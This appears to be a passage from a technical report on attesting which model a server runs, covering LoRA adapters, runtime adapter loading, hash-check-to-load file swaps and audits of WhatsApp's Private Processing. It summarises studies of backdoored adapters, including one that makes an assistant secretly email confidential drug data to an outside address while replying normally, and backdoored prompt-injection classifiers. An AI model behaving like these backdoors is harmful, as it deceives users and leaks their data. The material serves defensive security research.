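A server can add a LoRA adapter to change how its model behaves without overwriting any of the weights it loaded at startup. The adapter is a small set of extra weights whose output the server combines with the base model's. Operators use adapters to give many customers specialized models while keeping only one copy of the base model in GPU memory. A client can therefore rule out every kind of full weight update and still be wrong about which model it is using.

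### How an adapter changes a layer

Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying lists of numbers by weight matrices. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave the original matrix alone and add a second term:

output = W₀h + (α/r) B A h

- h is the layer's input, a list of k numbers.
- W₀ is the base model's weight matrix, with d rows and k columns. It stays frozen while the adapter trains.
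- A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. These two matrices hold the adapter's trained weights.
- r is the rank, a number much smaller than d and k.
- α is a constant. Dividing it by r gives the scaling factor, which sets how strongly the adapter affects the output.

The base matrix contains d × k numbers and the adapter contains r × (d + k). With d = k = 4,096 and r = 16, the base matrix has 16,777,216 numbers and the adapter has 131,072, or 0.78% as many. At two bytes per number, the adapter takes up about 0.26 MB and the base matrix about 34 MB.

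For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reduced the adapter to 35 MB by using rank 4 and adapting only some of the matrices. With these adapters, storing 100 specialized versions took about 354 GB, instead of the 35 TB needed for 100 full copies.

A small adapter can have a large effect. The researchers evaluated the model RoBERTa on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. It averaged 87.2 with an adapter of 0.3 million parameters and 86.4 when they retrained all 125 million of its own parameters.

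### Why the base model's digest stays correct

An operator can merge an adapter into the base model by replacing W₀ with W₀ + (α/r)BA. This changes the weights in GPU memory, much as a full weight update does. But a merged model can serve only one adapter at a time, so servers with many adapters usually keep them separate and compute the second term for each request.

In that case, W₀ stays byte-for-byte identical on disk and in GPU memory. A digest from startup is still correct, and hashing the base weights again would give the same value. Even a hardware record of the last write, like RATA's, would show no change if it covered only the base weights, because the adapter sits elsewhere in memory. All of this evidence would correctly identify the base model, but the client would be receiving answers from the base model plus an adapter it didn't know about.

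### Loading at startup and on request

vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* describes two ways to load adapters. The operator can list them when starting the server, giving each a name and a location. Alternatively, the server can load and unload them while it runs, either through an administrative call or through a plugin called a resolver. In both cases, a customer chooses an adapter by putting its name in the request's "model" field.

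With a resolver, an ordinary request can cause the server to load an adapter. According to vLLM's *LoRA Resolver Plugins*, when a request names an unknown adapter, the standard resolver looks for a folder of that name. If the folder exists, the resolver checks that the configuration file is valid and matches the base model, then loads the adapter and keeps it available for later requests. The document lists no check of the adapter's hash against an expected value. Another resolver downloads adapters from repositories on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The operator specifies which repositories it may use, but their contents can change.

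Loading on request is off by default and requires both LoRA support and a separate environment variable, `VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING`. vLLM warns that loading adapters this way is "not a secure operation" and tells operators to restrict the loading calls to trusted administrators. An earlier version of the warning explained that users might take part in managing the adapters. The server's ordinary API key covers the loading calls, though not the call for full weight updates. Customers who send prompts directly to the server need the same key, so any of them could load an adapter unless access is restricted further.

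The warning makes an exception for an isolated, fully trusted environment. A confidential VM does not qualify, because it does not protect against a caller with a valid key or an operator the client distrusts.

Many serving systems are designed to load adapters from outside the machine. Anyscale's *Deploy multi-LoRA adapters on LLMs* explains how Ray Serve LLM, which runs on top of vLLM, loads them from Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud storage. Each adapter is named after its folder, so anyone who can write to that folder can change what the name refers to. NVIDIA's *Fine-Tuning with LoRA* describes a mode in which a program checks a folder at regular intervals and loads whatever adapters have appeared there. If an administrator unloads an adapter but leaves its files in the folder, the next check may load it again.

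A client cannot rely on an adapter's name, or on a version label, to identify the model being served. vLLM has an option to replace an adapter in place under the same name, which is useful when training keeps producing new versions. An example in SGLang's *LoRA Serving* unloads an adapter named `lora0`, then uses that name for another adapter with a different rank, trained for a different task. A customer who sends the same request before and after the change gets answers from two different models.

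### A backdoored adapter that leaves no trace

In June 2026, *The Mole in the Model* (Kaplan, 2026) demonstrated an adapter with a backdoor, a hidden harmful behavior. The model acts as an assistant in a pharmaceutical laboratory and can send email. When a prompt contains confidential drug data, the model is meant to email the data to an outside address and then answer the user normally. The software company Red Hat reproduced this in September 2026 by loading the adapter into a vLLM server that was already running.

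The base model was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has about half a billion parameters. The adapter had 8.8 million, or 1.75% of the model, in a file of about 35 MB. Red Hat gave the same four prompts to the model before and after loading it:

| Prompt | Base model | With the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Email a colleague about moving a meeting | Normal | Normal |
| A question about public information | Normal | Normal |
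| Help write a section using confidential compound data | Normal | Emailed the data to an outside address |
| A second prompt designed to set off the backdoor | Normal | Emailed data to an outside address |

The email tool was a stand-in that wrote to a local file, and all the data was invented. In the confidential-data example that Red Hat prints in full, the visible reply did not mention the email.

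Red Hat then unloaded the adapter, and the server again listed only the base model. Loading the adapter had not changed any files on disk or left anything behind in the server, and the only log entry was a routine record of a successful request. An investigator might still find the adapter's file, since it had to be somewhere the server could read it.

Red Hat ran the test on a consumer graphics card, outside a confidential VM. Even with attestation, a client that checked the server before the adapter was loaded, while it was active and after it was removed would have received the same launch measurement and base-model digest each time.

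### How much four prompts prove

The test shows convincingly that a running vLLM server can gain and lose a harmful behavior without a restart, but it is much weaker evidence of how reliable such a backdoor is. Both trigger prompts worked, but even if they had been a random sample, the true success rate could be as low as 22% at 95% confidence, because 0.22 × 0.22 is about 0.05. By the same arithmetic, the backdoor could misfire on as many as 78% of harmless prompts, even though the two tested gave normal results.

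The four prompts also don't show how larger models would behave. Kaplan chose a model he calls "borderline-rubbish" because he could train it quickly on a desktop computer. In a larger model, the behavior might stay hidden more consistently, or the training might be less effective. Both publishers also sell products that they recommend as defenses against the threat.

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters to detect prompt injection and gave some of them a backdoor that made them classify attacks as harmless. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the strongest backdoors worked on all 60 attack prompts in the test set, while accuracy on unmodified prompts stayed near 95%. The effect also appeared in a model with 7 billion parameters and required fewer poisoned training examples. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*,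 Mada reports putting backdoors into five open-weight models of different architectures, using a single adapter for each. The threat therefore extends beyond very small models, though neither paper shows how the largest commercial models would respond.

Lelle's results partly contradict Red Hat's argument that nobody can find such a backdoor by scanning the adapter file. A simple statistic computed from the weights separated poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On the 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A scanner would need calibration for each base model and might still not work. Testing the adapter's behavior carried over better between models, but it worked best when the test prompts resembled the trigger, which a defender would not normally know.

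An adapter's digest identifies the adapter but does not establish that it is safe. Any safety evaluation tied to that digest has to cover the adapter and base model together.

### What an adapter-aware attestation must state

The model behind one answer is the base weights plus the scaled adapter that the server applied to that request. To identify it, a verifier needs five pieces of information:

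| Information | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Digest of the base model | The right adapter could be modifying the wrong model |
| Digest of the adapter | A different adapter could be using the expected name |
| Scaling factor | The adapter could be stronger or weaker than the tested version, or have no effect |
| Adapter used for this request | The answer could come from another adapter or from the base model alone |
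| Whether the set of adapters can change | The evidence could be out of date by the next request |

The scaling factor is easy to overlook because vLLM reads r and α from `adapter_config.json`, not from the weight file. In vLLM's sample configuration, r is 16 and α is 32, so the scaling factor is 2. Changing α to 64 would double the adapter's contribution, and changing it to 0 would remove it, without changing the weight file's digest. Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, therefore check an adapter's scaling and activation as well as its digest. The simplest remedy is to hash both files together.

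Even that does not cover the server's own settings. vLLM has an option that applies adapters only to chosen types of layer, so a server could load the right files but use only part of them. For some models that divide their layers into specialized "experts", the operator can also enable a mode in which whoever loads an adapter declares how its weights are arranged. vLLM does not check the declaration, and a wrong one produces garbage output without raising an error. Either the measured files must fix these settings or the evidence must include them.

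A client also can't easily tell which adapter served a request. The name in the request may not be enough, because vLLM can automatically apply a default adapter when a prompt contains, for example, audio. NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters*, the documentation for its Dynamo serving system, covers requests that name an adapter but get the base model's response. Its troubleshooting advice includes checking whether the machine handling the request has loaded the adapter. Some deployments use one machine to read the prompt and another to write the answer, and both need the adapter.

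vLLM's list of available models does not resolve this. It gives each adapter's name, location and base model, but no digest, and it describes the server rather than a particular answer. Measured code would have to record the digests of the adapter files when it loads them, keep them attached to the weights in memory, and return the relevant ones with each answer in a signed statement. The signed statements in *Trusted Model Environment* all carry one digest from startup, whereas a server with several adapters would need to select the digest for each request.

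### Fixing the adapters at startup or allowing a signed list

Red Hat recommends loading approved adapters only at startup and identifying each by its digest. vLLM's startup option takes an adapter's name and location, so other software has to check the files against their digests. If the measured files contain the approved digests and leave loading on request disabled, a client can learn from the launch evidence every adapter the server can load. The client still has to rule out other ways the weights could change, but it doesn't need to trust anyone to approve adapters later.

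This arrangement suits an operator with a few stable adapters. Suppose instead that 1,000 customers each update their adapter once a month, or about 33 updates a day. At LMSYS's 8.8 minutes per start for a 1 TB model, restarting for every update would keep each server out of use for almost five hours a day. Restarting once a day would cut this to 8.8 minutes, but a customer might wait a day for an urgent correction. Each change to the list would also produce a new reference value, which all 1,000 customers would have to accept even though most changes concerned someone else's adapter. Giving every customer a separate server would solve that problem but require 1,000 copies of the base model, which adapters were meant to avoid.

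Alternatively, the measured files can contain a public key instead of a list of adapters, and the server loads an adapter only if the adapter's digest appears on a list signed with the matching private key. The operator can then add adapters without a restart or a new reference value. Hashing a 35 MB file takes well under a second, but the server has to repeat the check every time it loads an adapter. Anyscale notes that vLLM keeps recently used adapters in memory and drops the ones unused for longest, so the server may have to load the same adapter many times.

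This flexibility requires the operator to maintain more software and manage keys. vLLM lets operators write their own resolvers, and a custom resolver could check the signed list. But the environment variable that resolvers need also enables the direct loading calls, so the operator would have to block those calls or route them through the same check. The list also needs a version number or an expiry date. Otherwise, someone could reuse an old list with a valid signature to load an adapter that its owner had withdrawn.

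The client's assurance now depends on whoever holds the private key. If the operator holds it, a client who distrusts the operator gains little, because the operator can sign a harmful adapter. A better arrangement for many customers is that each signs its own adapters and the server applies them only to that customer's requests. The operator then has to manage 1,000 public keys and tie each one securely to the right account, and each customer has to protect a private key and sign every update. Customers would still need the adapter's digest with each answer, because a valid signature shows only that the server was allowed to load an adapter, and several versions may be allowed at once.

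## Swapping a weight file between the hash check and the load

A list of approved digests protects a client only if the server loads the same bytes it hashed. Many programs hash a model file in one step and load it in another. IBM's *Signature verification*, for example, gives users a command that checks a downloaded model folder against IBM's signature. Another program later loads the model from that folder, and anyone who can write to the folder between the check and the load can change what that program reads.

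In November 2026, Li and colleagues tested such a swap inside a confidential VM. They built a service on Intel TDX that runs a secret LoRA adapter on a public base model, and compared two ways of loading the base model's weights. Both loaders hash the file and compare the hash with the same approved digest, but only one withstood a swap made just after the comparison.

### Three parties and a fixed image

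A cloud operator supplies the service's machine, network and storage. The adapter's owner wants to let others use it without handing over its weights, and the client wants answers without revealing its prompts. As is usual for confidential VMs, the owner and client both have to trust the software inside the VM, which here includes the inference library.

The base model doesn't have to be secret, but both parties still have to know which model it is. The same is true of the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. Replacing the tokenizer could turn the same prompt into different input without changing the weights.

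The approved software comes as a single initial RAM disk image containing a read-only file system with the application, its libraries and the public model files. The VM measures the kernel, the RAM disk and the boot parameters as it starts, and each party replays the boot log and checks it against approved values. The bootloader, GRUB, could in principle hash one copy of the RAM disk and start another, which would be the same problem at an earlier stage. The researchers read the GRUB code and confirmed that it measures the same contents it passes on for booting.

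The image also limits what can happen after boot. The program that runs the model uses an unprivileged user account. The image has no interactive console or cloud management agent, and it restricts kernel modules and process tracing. Once the service has loaded its adapter, it rejects a second key, so nobody can overwrite the model by sending another one.

### What each party checks before releasing a secret

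The owner's secret is the key that decrypts the adapter, and the client's is the prompt. Each party makes its own decision over its own connection:

1. The party opens a TLS connection and sends a random 32-byte challenge.
2. The service puts a 64-byte hash into the report's free field. As in the WhatsApp service, this ties the report to the challenge and the connection's public key. Here the hash also covers a session number, the party's role (client or owner), the name of the workload and a digest of the boot log.
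3. The party recomputes that hash from its own values and checks the rest of the report.
4. The party signs the hash with its own credential, so that the service knows which role it is dealing with.
5. The owner sends the decryption key, or the client sends the prompt.

A party releases its secret only if four conditions all hold:

release = valid signature ∧ acceptable platform ∧ approved application ∧ matching connection

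Including the role in the hash prevents someone from passing off a client's connection as the owner's. Neither party has to see the other's checks, and the service does not approve anything for them.

The researchers booted the approved image three times, and both parties accepted it each time. They then booted a modified program that still reported the old workload name, and an image with altered boot parameters. The verifiers rejected both, and neither the key nor a prompt left its owner. In a separate test on recorded reports, the verifier rejected all 18 cases in which the researchers changed part of the connection data.

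The second condition, an acceptable platform, is the weak point in these results. Intel's attestation service gives each machine a patch status, and the researchers' cloud machine was "OutOfDate". According to Intel's *Platform TCB*, this means its firmware or software lacks the latest security updates. The verifiers refused the machine under a strict policy, so the researchers wrote one that accepts this status but keeps the other checks, such as those for revoked certificates and disabled debugging. They also ran without Secure Boot.

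Clients fairly often accept a platform that is behind on patches. Intel explains that cloud providers need time to patch all their machines after an update, and that customers may have to tolerate the lag within defined limits. It recommends checking how old the platform's patch level is and which security advisories apply, and one of its sample policies allows seven months. A client who accepts an out-of-date platform without such limits could be relying on memory protection with a known, unpatched flaw, and everything else in the design depends on that protection.

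### Two loaders and two conditions

The service uses OpenVINO, Intel's open-source inference library. OpenVINO can build a text-generation model either from the path to a model folder or from a model description and weights that the calling program has already read. The two loaders in the study correspond to these options.

The verified-byte loader first checks that the set of file names exactly matches the approved list. It then reads each file into memory, hashes those bytes and builds the model from them, without opening the path again. It treats the tokenizer and configuration files the same way as the weights. After converting the weights to the library's format, it hashes them again to confirm that the conversion did not change their contents.

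The path loader makes the same digest checks, then gives the library the path and lets it read the file again.

Li and colleagues state two conditions that a load has to meet:

H(b) = h_b

b_SDK = b_verified

Here b is the content of the file that the loader checks, H is the hash function, and h_b is the approved digest. The loader hashed b_verified, and the inference library (the software development kit, or SDK) receives b_SDK. The first condition requires the checked bytes to be the approved ones, and the second requires the library to use those same bytes.

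Suppose the approved file contains b₀ and an attacker replaces it with b₁ just after the check:

| Step | Verified-byte loader | Path loader |
|---|---|---|
| Read the file | Gets b₀ | Gets b₀ |
| Compare the hash with h_b | Match | Match |
| Attacker replaces the file | b₀ is still in memory | The path now leads to b₁ |
| Build the model | From b₀ | From b₁ |
| H(b) = h_b | Holds | Holds |
| b_SDK = b_verified | Holds | Fails |

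The path loader can therefore meet the first condition but not the second. A log of its checks would be accurate and contain the approved digest, even though the model was loaded from another file. If the file cannot change between the two reads, the second condition holds for the path loader too.

### What happened when the file changed

To test this, the researchers put the base model's files where they could be overwritten. They ran 96 fresh processes across 12 paired blocks and collected 1,080 answers.

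| When the base weights changed | Verified-byte loader | Path loader |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 180 answers | The same 180 answers |
| After the check | All 180 answers stayed the same | All 180 answers changed |
| Before the check | Rejected | Rejected |

The change before the hash check affected 24 processes, all of which stopped before anyone submitted a prompt. This confirms that both loaders compare digests correctly. The owner had already sent the adapter's key, because in this setup the service checked the base files only after receiving it. In the fixed image, the VM measures the base files at boot, so a changed file should lead the owner to refuse to send the key.

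The 180 answers for each loader apparently came from 12 swaps, since the totals work out at 15 answers per process and each process loads its model once. That would be weak evidence if the outcome depended on chance, but the outcome follows from how the loaders work, and the experiment mainly confirms that the code behaves as designed.

The researchers then used a read-only image. Both loaders gave identical answers in all 144 comparisons, and the operating system refused all 24 attempts by the service's own unprivileged account to write to the model files. On such an image, the verified-byte loader gives no extra protection against a file swap. But an administrator inside the VM could mount another folder over a read-only file's path without changing the file, and the path loader would then read the wrong file. The fixed image guards against this by giving no one an administrator login.

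### How hard the swap is in practice

Li and colleagues chose the moment of the swap themselves, so we cannot infer from their results how often a real attacker would manage to swap the file between the check and the load. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes a similar flaw that security researchers at the company Zafran found in diffusers, a Hugging Face library for image, video and audio models that is downloaded about 7 million times a month.

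Some models come with their own code, and the diffusers library is meant to ask the user before running it. The library downloaded a model's configuration file, checked whether it called for custom code, and then downloaded the rest of the repository in a separate request. By default, each request fetched the latest version. An attacker who changed the repository between the two requests could run code that the library had not checked.

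The gap lasted about 0.3 seconds, too short for an attacker to target a particular download. But the owner of a popular repository could swap the malicious version in and out from time to time and catch some of the many people downloading. In version 0.38.0, Hugging Face fixed the flaw by moving the check to the step that loads the code. Zaban and Shani also recommend requesting a specific version of a repository, so that both requests return the same files. Their case concerns code, but weights fetched in two requests would have the same problem.

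An intruder inside a confidential VM who can write to the model folder can watch for the hash check to finish, then swap the file. A hostile cloud operator who controls only the storage has a harder task. Linux normally keeps recently read file data in memory, so the second read may get the checked bytes from the VM's protected memory instead of the disk. But Linux discards that data when memory runs short, which is likely with a very large model, and the operator can pause the VM for as long as a swap takes.

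The gap may also continue after the library opens the file. According to OpenVINO's *Optimizing memory usage*, the library by default maps weight files into memory and fetches data only when needed. With the path loader, the library might therefore read parts of the file some time after opening it, a possibility the TDX study does not examine. Mapping could also undermine a verified-byte loader that hashes a mapped file and then builds the model from the mapping, because a later write to the file may still change the mapped bytes. To avoid this, the program needs its own copy of the bytes, as in the study.

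### Testing that the adapter does something

Even an adapter that passes a digest check and loads correctly may have no effect on the answers. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, examined public adapters for the model Llama 3.1 and found one, offered as a coding specialist, that does practically nothing. Its file is 160 MB, but its total change to the weights has a size of 0.02, compared with 1.07 to 16.6 for the four adapters they accepted. It changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point on every test they ran.

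Li and colleagues check the adapter's structure and its effect separately. Their adapter modifies seven weight matrices in each of the 28 layers of Qwen3-0.6B. Each modification needs two small matrices, so the service checks that the adapter has 28 × 7 × 2 = 392 of them, with the right names, shapes and number format, and that its scaling factor is 2. The researchers altered these properties in 36 ways, and the service rejected the adapter each time.

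The experiment measured the effect by running 48 prompts in three modes and repeating the whole set three times. One mode, "disabled", had no adapter. In another, "zero scale", the service loaded the real adapter but multiplied its contribution by zero.

| Comparison | Result | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Enabled and disabled | 144 of 144 pairs differed | The adapter changes the answers |
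| Enabled and zero scale | 144 of 144 pairs differed | The change comes from the adapter's contribution |
| Disabled and zero scale | 144 of 144 pairs matched | A loaded adapter with zero scale leaves only the base model |

Confirming that an adapter is in memory is not enough, because the zero-scale mode would pass that check even though its answers come from the base model alone. The service always picks the most likely next token, so the repetitions add little and the evidence amounts to about 48 distinct prompts. That is plenty for this adapter, given how uniform the result is.

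The adapter, which extracts booking details from conversations about hotels and restaurants, also improved accuracy. With it, the protected service got every detail right in 60% of 400 dialogues. The base model without the adapter did so in 14.25%, even with three worked examples in each prompt.

A difference between "on" and "off" shows that an adapter is having an effect, but the digest and the structural check have to establish which adapter it is. Aharon and colleagues found another adapter that was listed for Llama 3.1 but trained on Llama 3. On the wrong base it changed the model's behavior a great deal, mostly by adding noise, so it would easily pass an on/off test. Such mismatches are common. Of 80 public adapters that they sampled at random, only six both named the right base model and made a meaningful change.

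An adapter can also be active for only part of an answer. *LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) speeds up a server by dropping each request's adapter partway through and letting the base model finish. In one medical test, dropping the adapter after the first generated token skipped 92% of its work during generation and lowered accuracy by only 0.63 percentage points. Such a server's output would often still differ from the base model's, and the on/off test would then report an active adapter.

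Comparing complete answers with those of a trusted run would catch more. In the TDX study, the protected service and a direct run of the model in the same VM produced the same tokens for all 400 dialogues. But the two runs share the code that applies the adapter, so a fault there would affect both. A run on separate hardware is more independent, but its output matches much less exactly. With the same adapter and length limits, a GPU version gave the same text for only 310 of the 400 dialogues, because it used different hardware, software and number formats. A client who treated every difference as tampering would raise a false alarm on more than a fifth of these dialogues.

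The client of the finished service cannot run the on/off test. The on and off modes exist only in research images, which have their own measurements, and the service image has no controls for disabling the adapter or changing its scale. Those controls have to be left out because, as OpenVINO's adapter guide shows, a program can choose a different adapter or strength for each call without rebuilding the model. The client therefore has to rely on the researchers' tests and on the measurement of an image without those controls.

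### What the checks cost

The researchers measured overhead over 12 boots of the VM, with 1,152 timed requests. They compared the two loaders with each other, and the full service with running the model directly in the same VM. A ratio above 1 means the first item in the row was slower.

| Comparison | Time ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Startup, verified-byte loader to path loader | 1.0806 | 0.9011 to 1.2951 |
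| Each request, service to direct run, verified-byte loader | 1.0094 | 1.0064 to 1.0126 |
| Each request, service to direct run, path loader | 1.0045 | 1.0006 to 1.0082 |
| Model's computing time only, service to direct run, verified-byte loader | 1.0014 | 0.9985 to 1.0043 |

The service took a median of 6.2 seconds to start with the verified-byte loader and 5.6 seconds with the path loader. Twelve boots are too few to tell whether the safer verified-byte loader slows startup, since the interval for its effect runs from 10% faster to 30% slower. Once the model was running, the choice of loader made almost no difference to request time, which averaged 1.445 seconds with one and 1.447 seconds with the other.

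The full service added about 10 milliseconds, or 0.9%, to each request, nearly all of it outside the model's computation. For the shortest requests, it added 2.2%. The baseline also ran inside TDX, so these figures exclude any slowdown from TDX itself compared with an ordinary VM.

These numbers come from a very small model on a CPU. Its base files total about 393 MiB and fit in the boot image. A 70-billion-parameter model at 140 GB is about 340 times as large, and keeping it in a RAM disk would be impractical on most machines. The verified-byte loader might also need room for a second copy while it builds the model, unless it reads, checks and converts one piece at a time. On a GPU server, the weights must also move to the GPU after the library receives them, and the study did not test that step.

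### After the model is in memory

Both conditions concern the moment the library receives the weights. Li and colleagues did not try to alter the model after that. They rely on the image's restrictions and on an interface that has no call that replaces weights or switches adapters.

If a server accepts weight transfers while it runs, as vLLM can, the two conditions would hold only for the original load. The server would have to apply them again to every transfer and every new adapter.

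The study avoids this by serving one adapter for the life of the VM. The researchers leave updates and shared servers to future work. They suggest an experiment in which requests alternate between adapters from different owners on one base model, while testers check which in-memory adapter each request used.

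## Unmeasured files in WhatsApp's Private Processing

Li and colleagues could fit their whole service into one measured image because their model was small and never changed. WhatsApp's Private Processing, which summarizes users' messages and offers writing suggestions, changes more often. It gets a new base image every week to pick up the latest kernel updates, and Meta replaces the models on no fixed schedule. The service's confidential VMs therefore load models, prompts and other files from an untrusted host computer after the launch measurement.

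The orchestrator and the language models run in separate AMD confidential VMs, and the models use NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Meta hired two security companies, Trail of Bits and NCC Group, to examine the service before launch. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of six Trail of Bits consultants, who had the source code and access to running machines. It lists 28 issues, eight of high severity. Meta fully fixed 16, partly fixed four, and left open eight that were of low severity or informational. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) describes NCC Group's review, which took 115 person-days and produced 21 findings, 16 of which Meta fixed.

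In April 2026, Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* presented the main findings to a wider audience. Two of the high-severity findings support its advice that developers treat anything a VM loads as potentially hostile unless they measure it.

### Settings and hardware tables outside the measurement

When one of these VMs started, the host gave it a disk image with settings, certificates and other files. One file set environment variables, which are named values that Linux passes to a program when it starts, and some of these can make the program load extra code. Hess and colleagues found that no measurement covered this file, so anyone who controlled the host could have run their own code inside the VM with full privileges. That code could have replaced the model or the software that checks the model's digest. Clients would still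 have received a valid report with the expected launch measurement.

Meta now accepts only a fixed set of variables from this file. Each value can be at most 50 characters long and can contain only letters, digits, dots, underscores and dashes.

The other finding concerns ACPI tables, which describe a computer's hardware to its operating system. In a VM, the hypervisor supplies these tables. They can contain small programs that can read and write memory, which the kernel runs while setting up devices. AMD's launch measurement covers the VM's initial memory, but the tables arrived separately and were not measured. A hostile hypervisor could have used them to read messages or alter software without changing the measurement.

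Meta fixed this with a new bootloader based on Google's Project Oak. The launch measurement now includes the expected hash of the table, and the bootloader compares the table it receives with that hash. Trail of Bits writes in its summary that any tampering will now change the measurement, but according to its full report, the measurement stays the same and the bootloader catches the altered table. A client can rely on that check because the measurement also covers the bootloader.

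The auditors found similar weaknesses in other inputs that the VM accepted from outside. The first row of this table comes from Bakos Lang and colleagues, and the others come from Hess and colleagues.

| What the VM accepted | What could have gone wrong | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Network interfaces offered by the hypervisor | Private data could leave the VM through them | Meta removed them, and traffic now uses a few controlled channels |
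| Input and output ports shared with the hypervisor | The hypervisor could send harmful data to the VM's drivers | The kernel allows only listed ports |
| File names on the host's disk image | A specially chosen name could put a file in the wrong place | The VM copies only files that Meta has listed by exact name |
| A GPU whose attestation report it had not checked | A fake device could pose as a protected GPU and record data | The VM checks the GPU's report before it starts the service |

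At the time of the audit, attestation reports contained no nonce from the client, so an attacker who broke into one VM and copied its TLS key could also have reused that VM's report indefinitely on an ordinary machine, running any model they liked. Meta has since added a client nonce.

Clients also accepted reports from any AMD chip, including chips whose signing keys researchers had extracted and published online. In response, Meta began publishing digests of its own chips' certificates. Hess and colleagues consider this only a partial fix, because outsiders cannot tell from the digests whether a chip is sound.

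### Model files that could run code

Private Processing originally read its model weights from pickle files. Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and a pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding them. Some objects can only be rebuilt by calling a function, so the format allows a file to specify a function and its inputs, which the loader then calls. Whoever writes the file can choose a function unrelated to the weights, such as one that runs a system command. The command runs as soon as the server loads the model, before any user sends a prompt.

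A digest check does not prevent this, because a file with hidden code has a digest too. Meta's promise to users depends on outside researchers being able to inspect the code that handles messages, but Meta does not give them the weights, so they could not have inspected code inside a weight file. Even reviewers with access might have missed it, since attackers have found ways to disguise code in model files. Hess and colleagues nevertheless rated the issue informational and judged it hard to exploit.

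They recommended a restricted loading mode in PyTorch, the library Meta was using, and, in the longer term, a safer file format. Meta switched to vLLM and now uses safetensors, a format that stores the numbers and a description of how they are arranged, with no instructions for the loader to run.

Meta says none of its private files contain code. Its list of logged files includes a "kernel cache" category for the language model, which presumably holds compiled GPU programs. Researchers should be able to inspect it under Meta's rule, but the white paper does not say whether they can.

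A model can leak information without containing any code. Hess and colleagues describe a model trained to give a much longer reply whenever a message contains certain words. Encryption hides the text of a reply but not its length, so someone watching the network could learn which messages contained those words. The safetensors format would not prevent this, since the behavior is in the weights. Hess and colleagues rated the risk low, and Meta had not fixed it when they finished their review.

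### How the VM checks a model before using it

The package loader, part of the measured main file system, handles packages that arrive later. It works in four steps:

1. Before the VM starts, the host places a package in a shared folder, together with a list of expected digests and a transparency proof. The proof is a signature from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, showing that Meta submitted the package's digest to a log.
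2. The loader copies the package into the VM.
3. It hashes the copy and checks the result against the expected digest and the proof.
4. If both match, the VM starts the software in the package.

Meta gives this order for containers, the packages that hold the service's programs. The order matters because the host can still write to the shared folder, so a loader that hashed a file there and read it again later would have the same weakness as the path loader in the TDX study. The startup service for models and prompts, whose settings Hess and colleagues reproduce, also stores the files in the VM's memory and verifies their proofs.

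If a file failed that service's check, the service reported an error, but the VM started the main program anyway. The auditors confirmed this by altering a file so that it no longer matched its digest. A user could not have noticed, because the launch measurement correctly identified the software that Meta had built, and the flaw was in that software. Meta corrected the startup order, and in a repeat test the main program did not start.

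Different versions of a container can run on the same base image, so the client needs the container's proof as well as the launch measurement to identify the inference server's version. The container's digests cover its programs and configuration. If that configuration includes vLLM's startup settings, researchers can check whether the server accepts new weights while running.

A VM loads its container only once, and Meta has to reset the VM to install another version. Meta gives the TOCTOU gap as the reason. The white paper says that the VM verifies models before loading them, but not that it loads them only once.

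### New evidence for each session

In the design that Bakos Lang and colleagues reviewed, a VM created its TLS key at startup and could keep using it for as long as it ran. Each session now gets a new key and a new report, and the evidence also includes the current revocation list, which names files that Meta has withdrawn. Whoever is connecting then accepts a file only if:

- the file belongs to a trusted category, such as language models for the model VMs
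- its approval has not expired
- its proof has a valid signature from a trusted key
- the revocation list is itself valid
- the file is not on that list.

For the second condition, the VM needs the correct time, because a hostile host might turn the clock back to make an expired file look current. To prevent this, the VM gets an authenticated time from the network when it boots, then keeps time with a processor counter that the hypervisor cannot influence. The user's phone also sends its own time. When the orchestrator checks another VM, it uses the later of the two times.

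These checks give a client more information than a new report of the launch measurement would. Suppose a VM starts on Monday and Meta revokes its model on Tuesday. Once the VM has the updated list, new sessions will fail, even though the VM has not restarted.

Meta says this process lets clients trust the VMs at all times. That claim is too strong for the weights, because the white paper describes no step that rehashes them after loading.

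Meta has made such a change harder by disabling interactive logins and minimizing the software in the VM. It also turns off vLLM's persistent KV cache, so results computed for one request cannot influence the next.

### What a client learns about the model

If the phone verifies the orchestrator and the orchestrator verifies the model VMs, the phone has good evidence that the model came from a file whose digest Meta had logged and not withdrawn. But because the weights are private, the phone has no evidence of how that model behaves.

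Hess and colleagues reported in 2025 that outside reviewers could examine the private files under a confidentiality agreement. The 2026 white paper says only that Meta maintains the files internally. A logged digest still has some value. If Meta later gave an auditor a set of weights, the auditor could check them against the digest and detect whether Meta had substituted a better-behaved model for the audit.

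WhatsApp users can turn on a report that is off by default. It includes attestation information for every confidential VM that processed their data and digests of files that those VMs loaded. The white paper gives integrity models and trending topics as examples. If the report also lists the main language model, two users could compare reports to see whether they had the same one, and a single user could see when it changed.

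The digest may not identify a model completely, however. A model or set of prompts is a folder that can contain several files. When Hess and colleagues examined the system, Meta hashed each file, arranged the hashes in order of file name, and hashed the result:

D = H(H(f₁) ‖ H(f₂) ‖ … ‖ H(fₙ))

Here f₁ to fₙ are the contents of the files, H is the hash function SHA-256, and ‖ denotes concatenation. The file names determine the order but are not hashed, so renaming the files leaves D unchanged as long as their order stays the same.

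The server, however, uses the file names to determine what each file is for. Two folders with the same digest could therefore make it use different prompts or load different files as its weights. The auditors recommended packing each folder, including the file names, into a single archive and hashing the archive.

Meta left this issue open. It replied that private files cannot run unmeasured code and that its internal reviews and access controls make an attack less feasible. The first point addresses the risk of hidden code, but it does not help a client verify which weights the server loaded. The 2026 white paper does not explain how Meta now computes a folder's digest.

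### How much the log can prove

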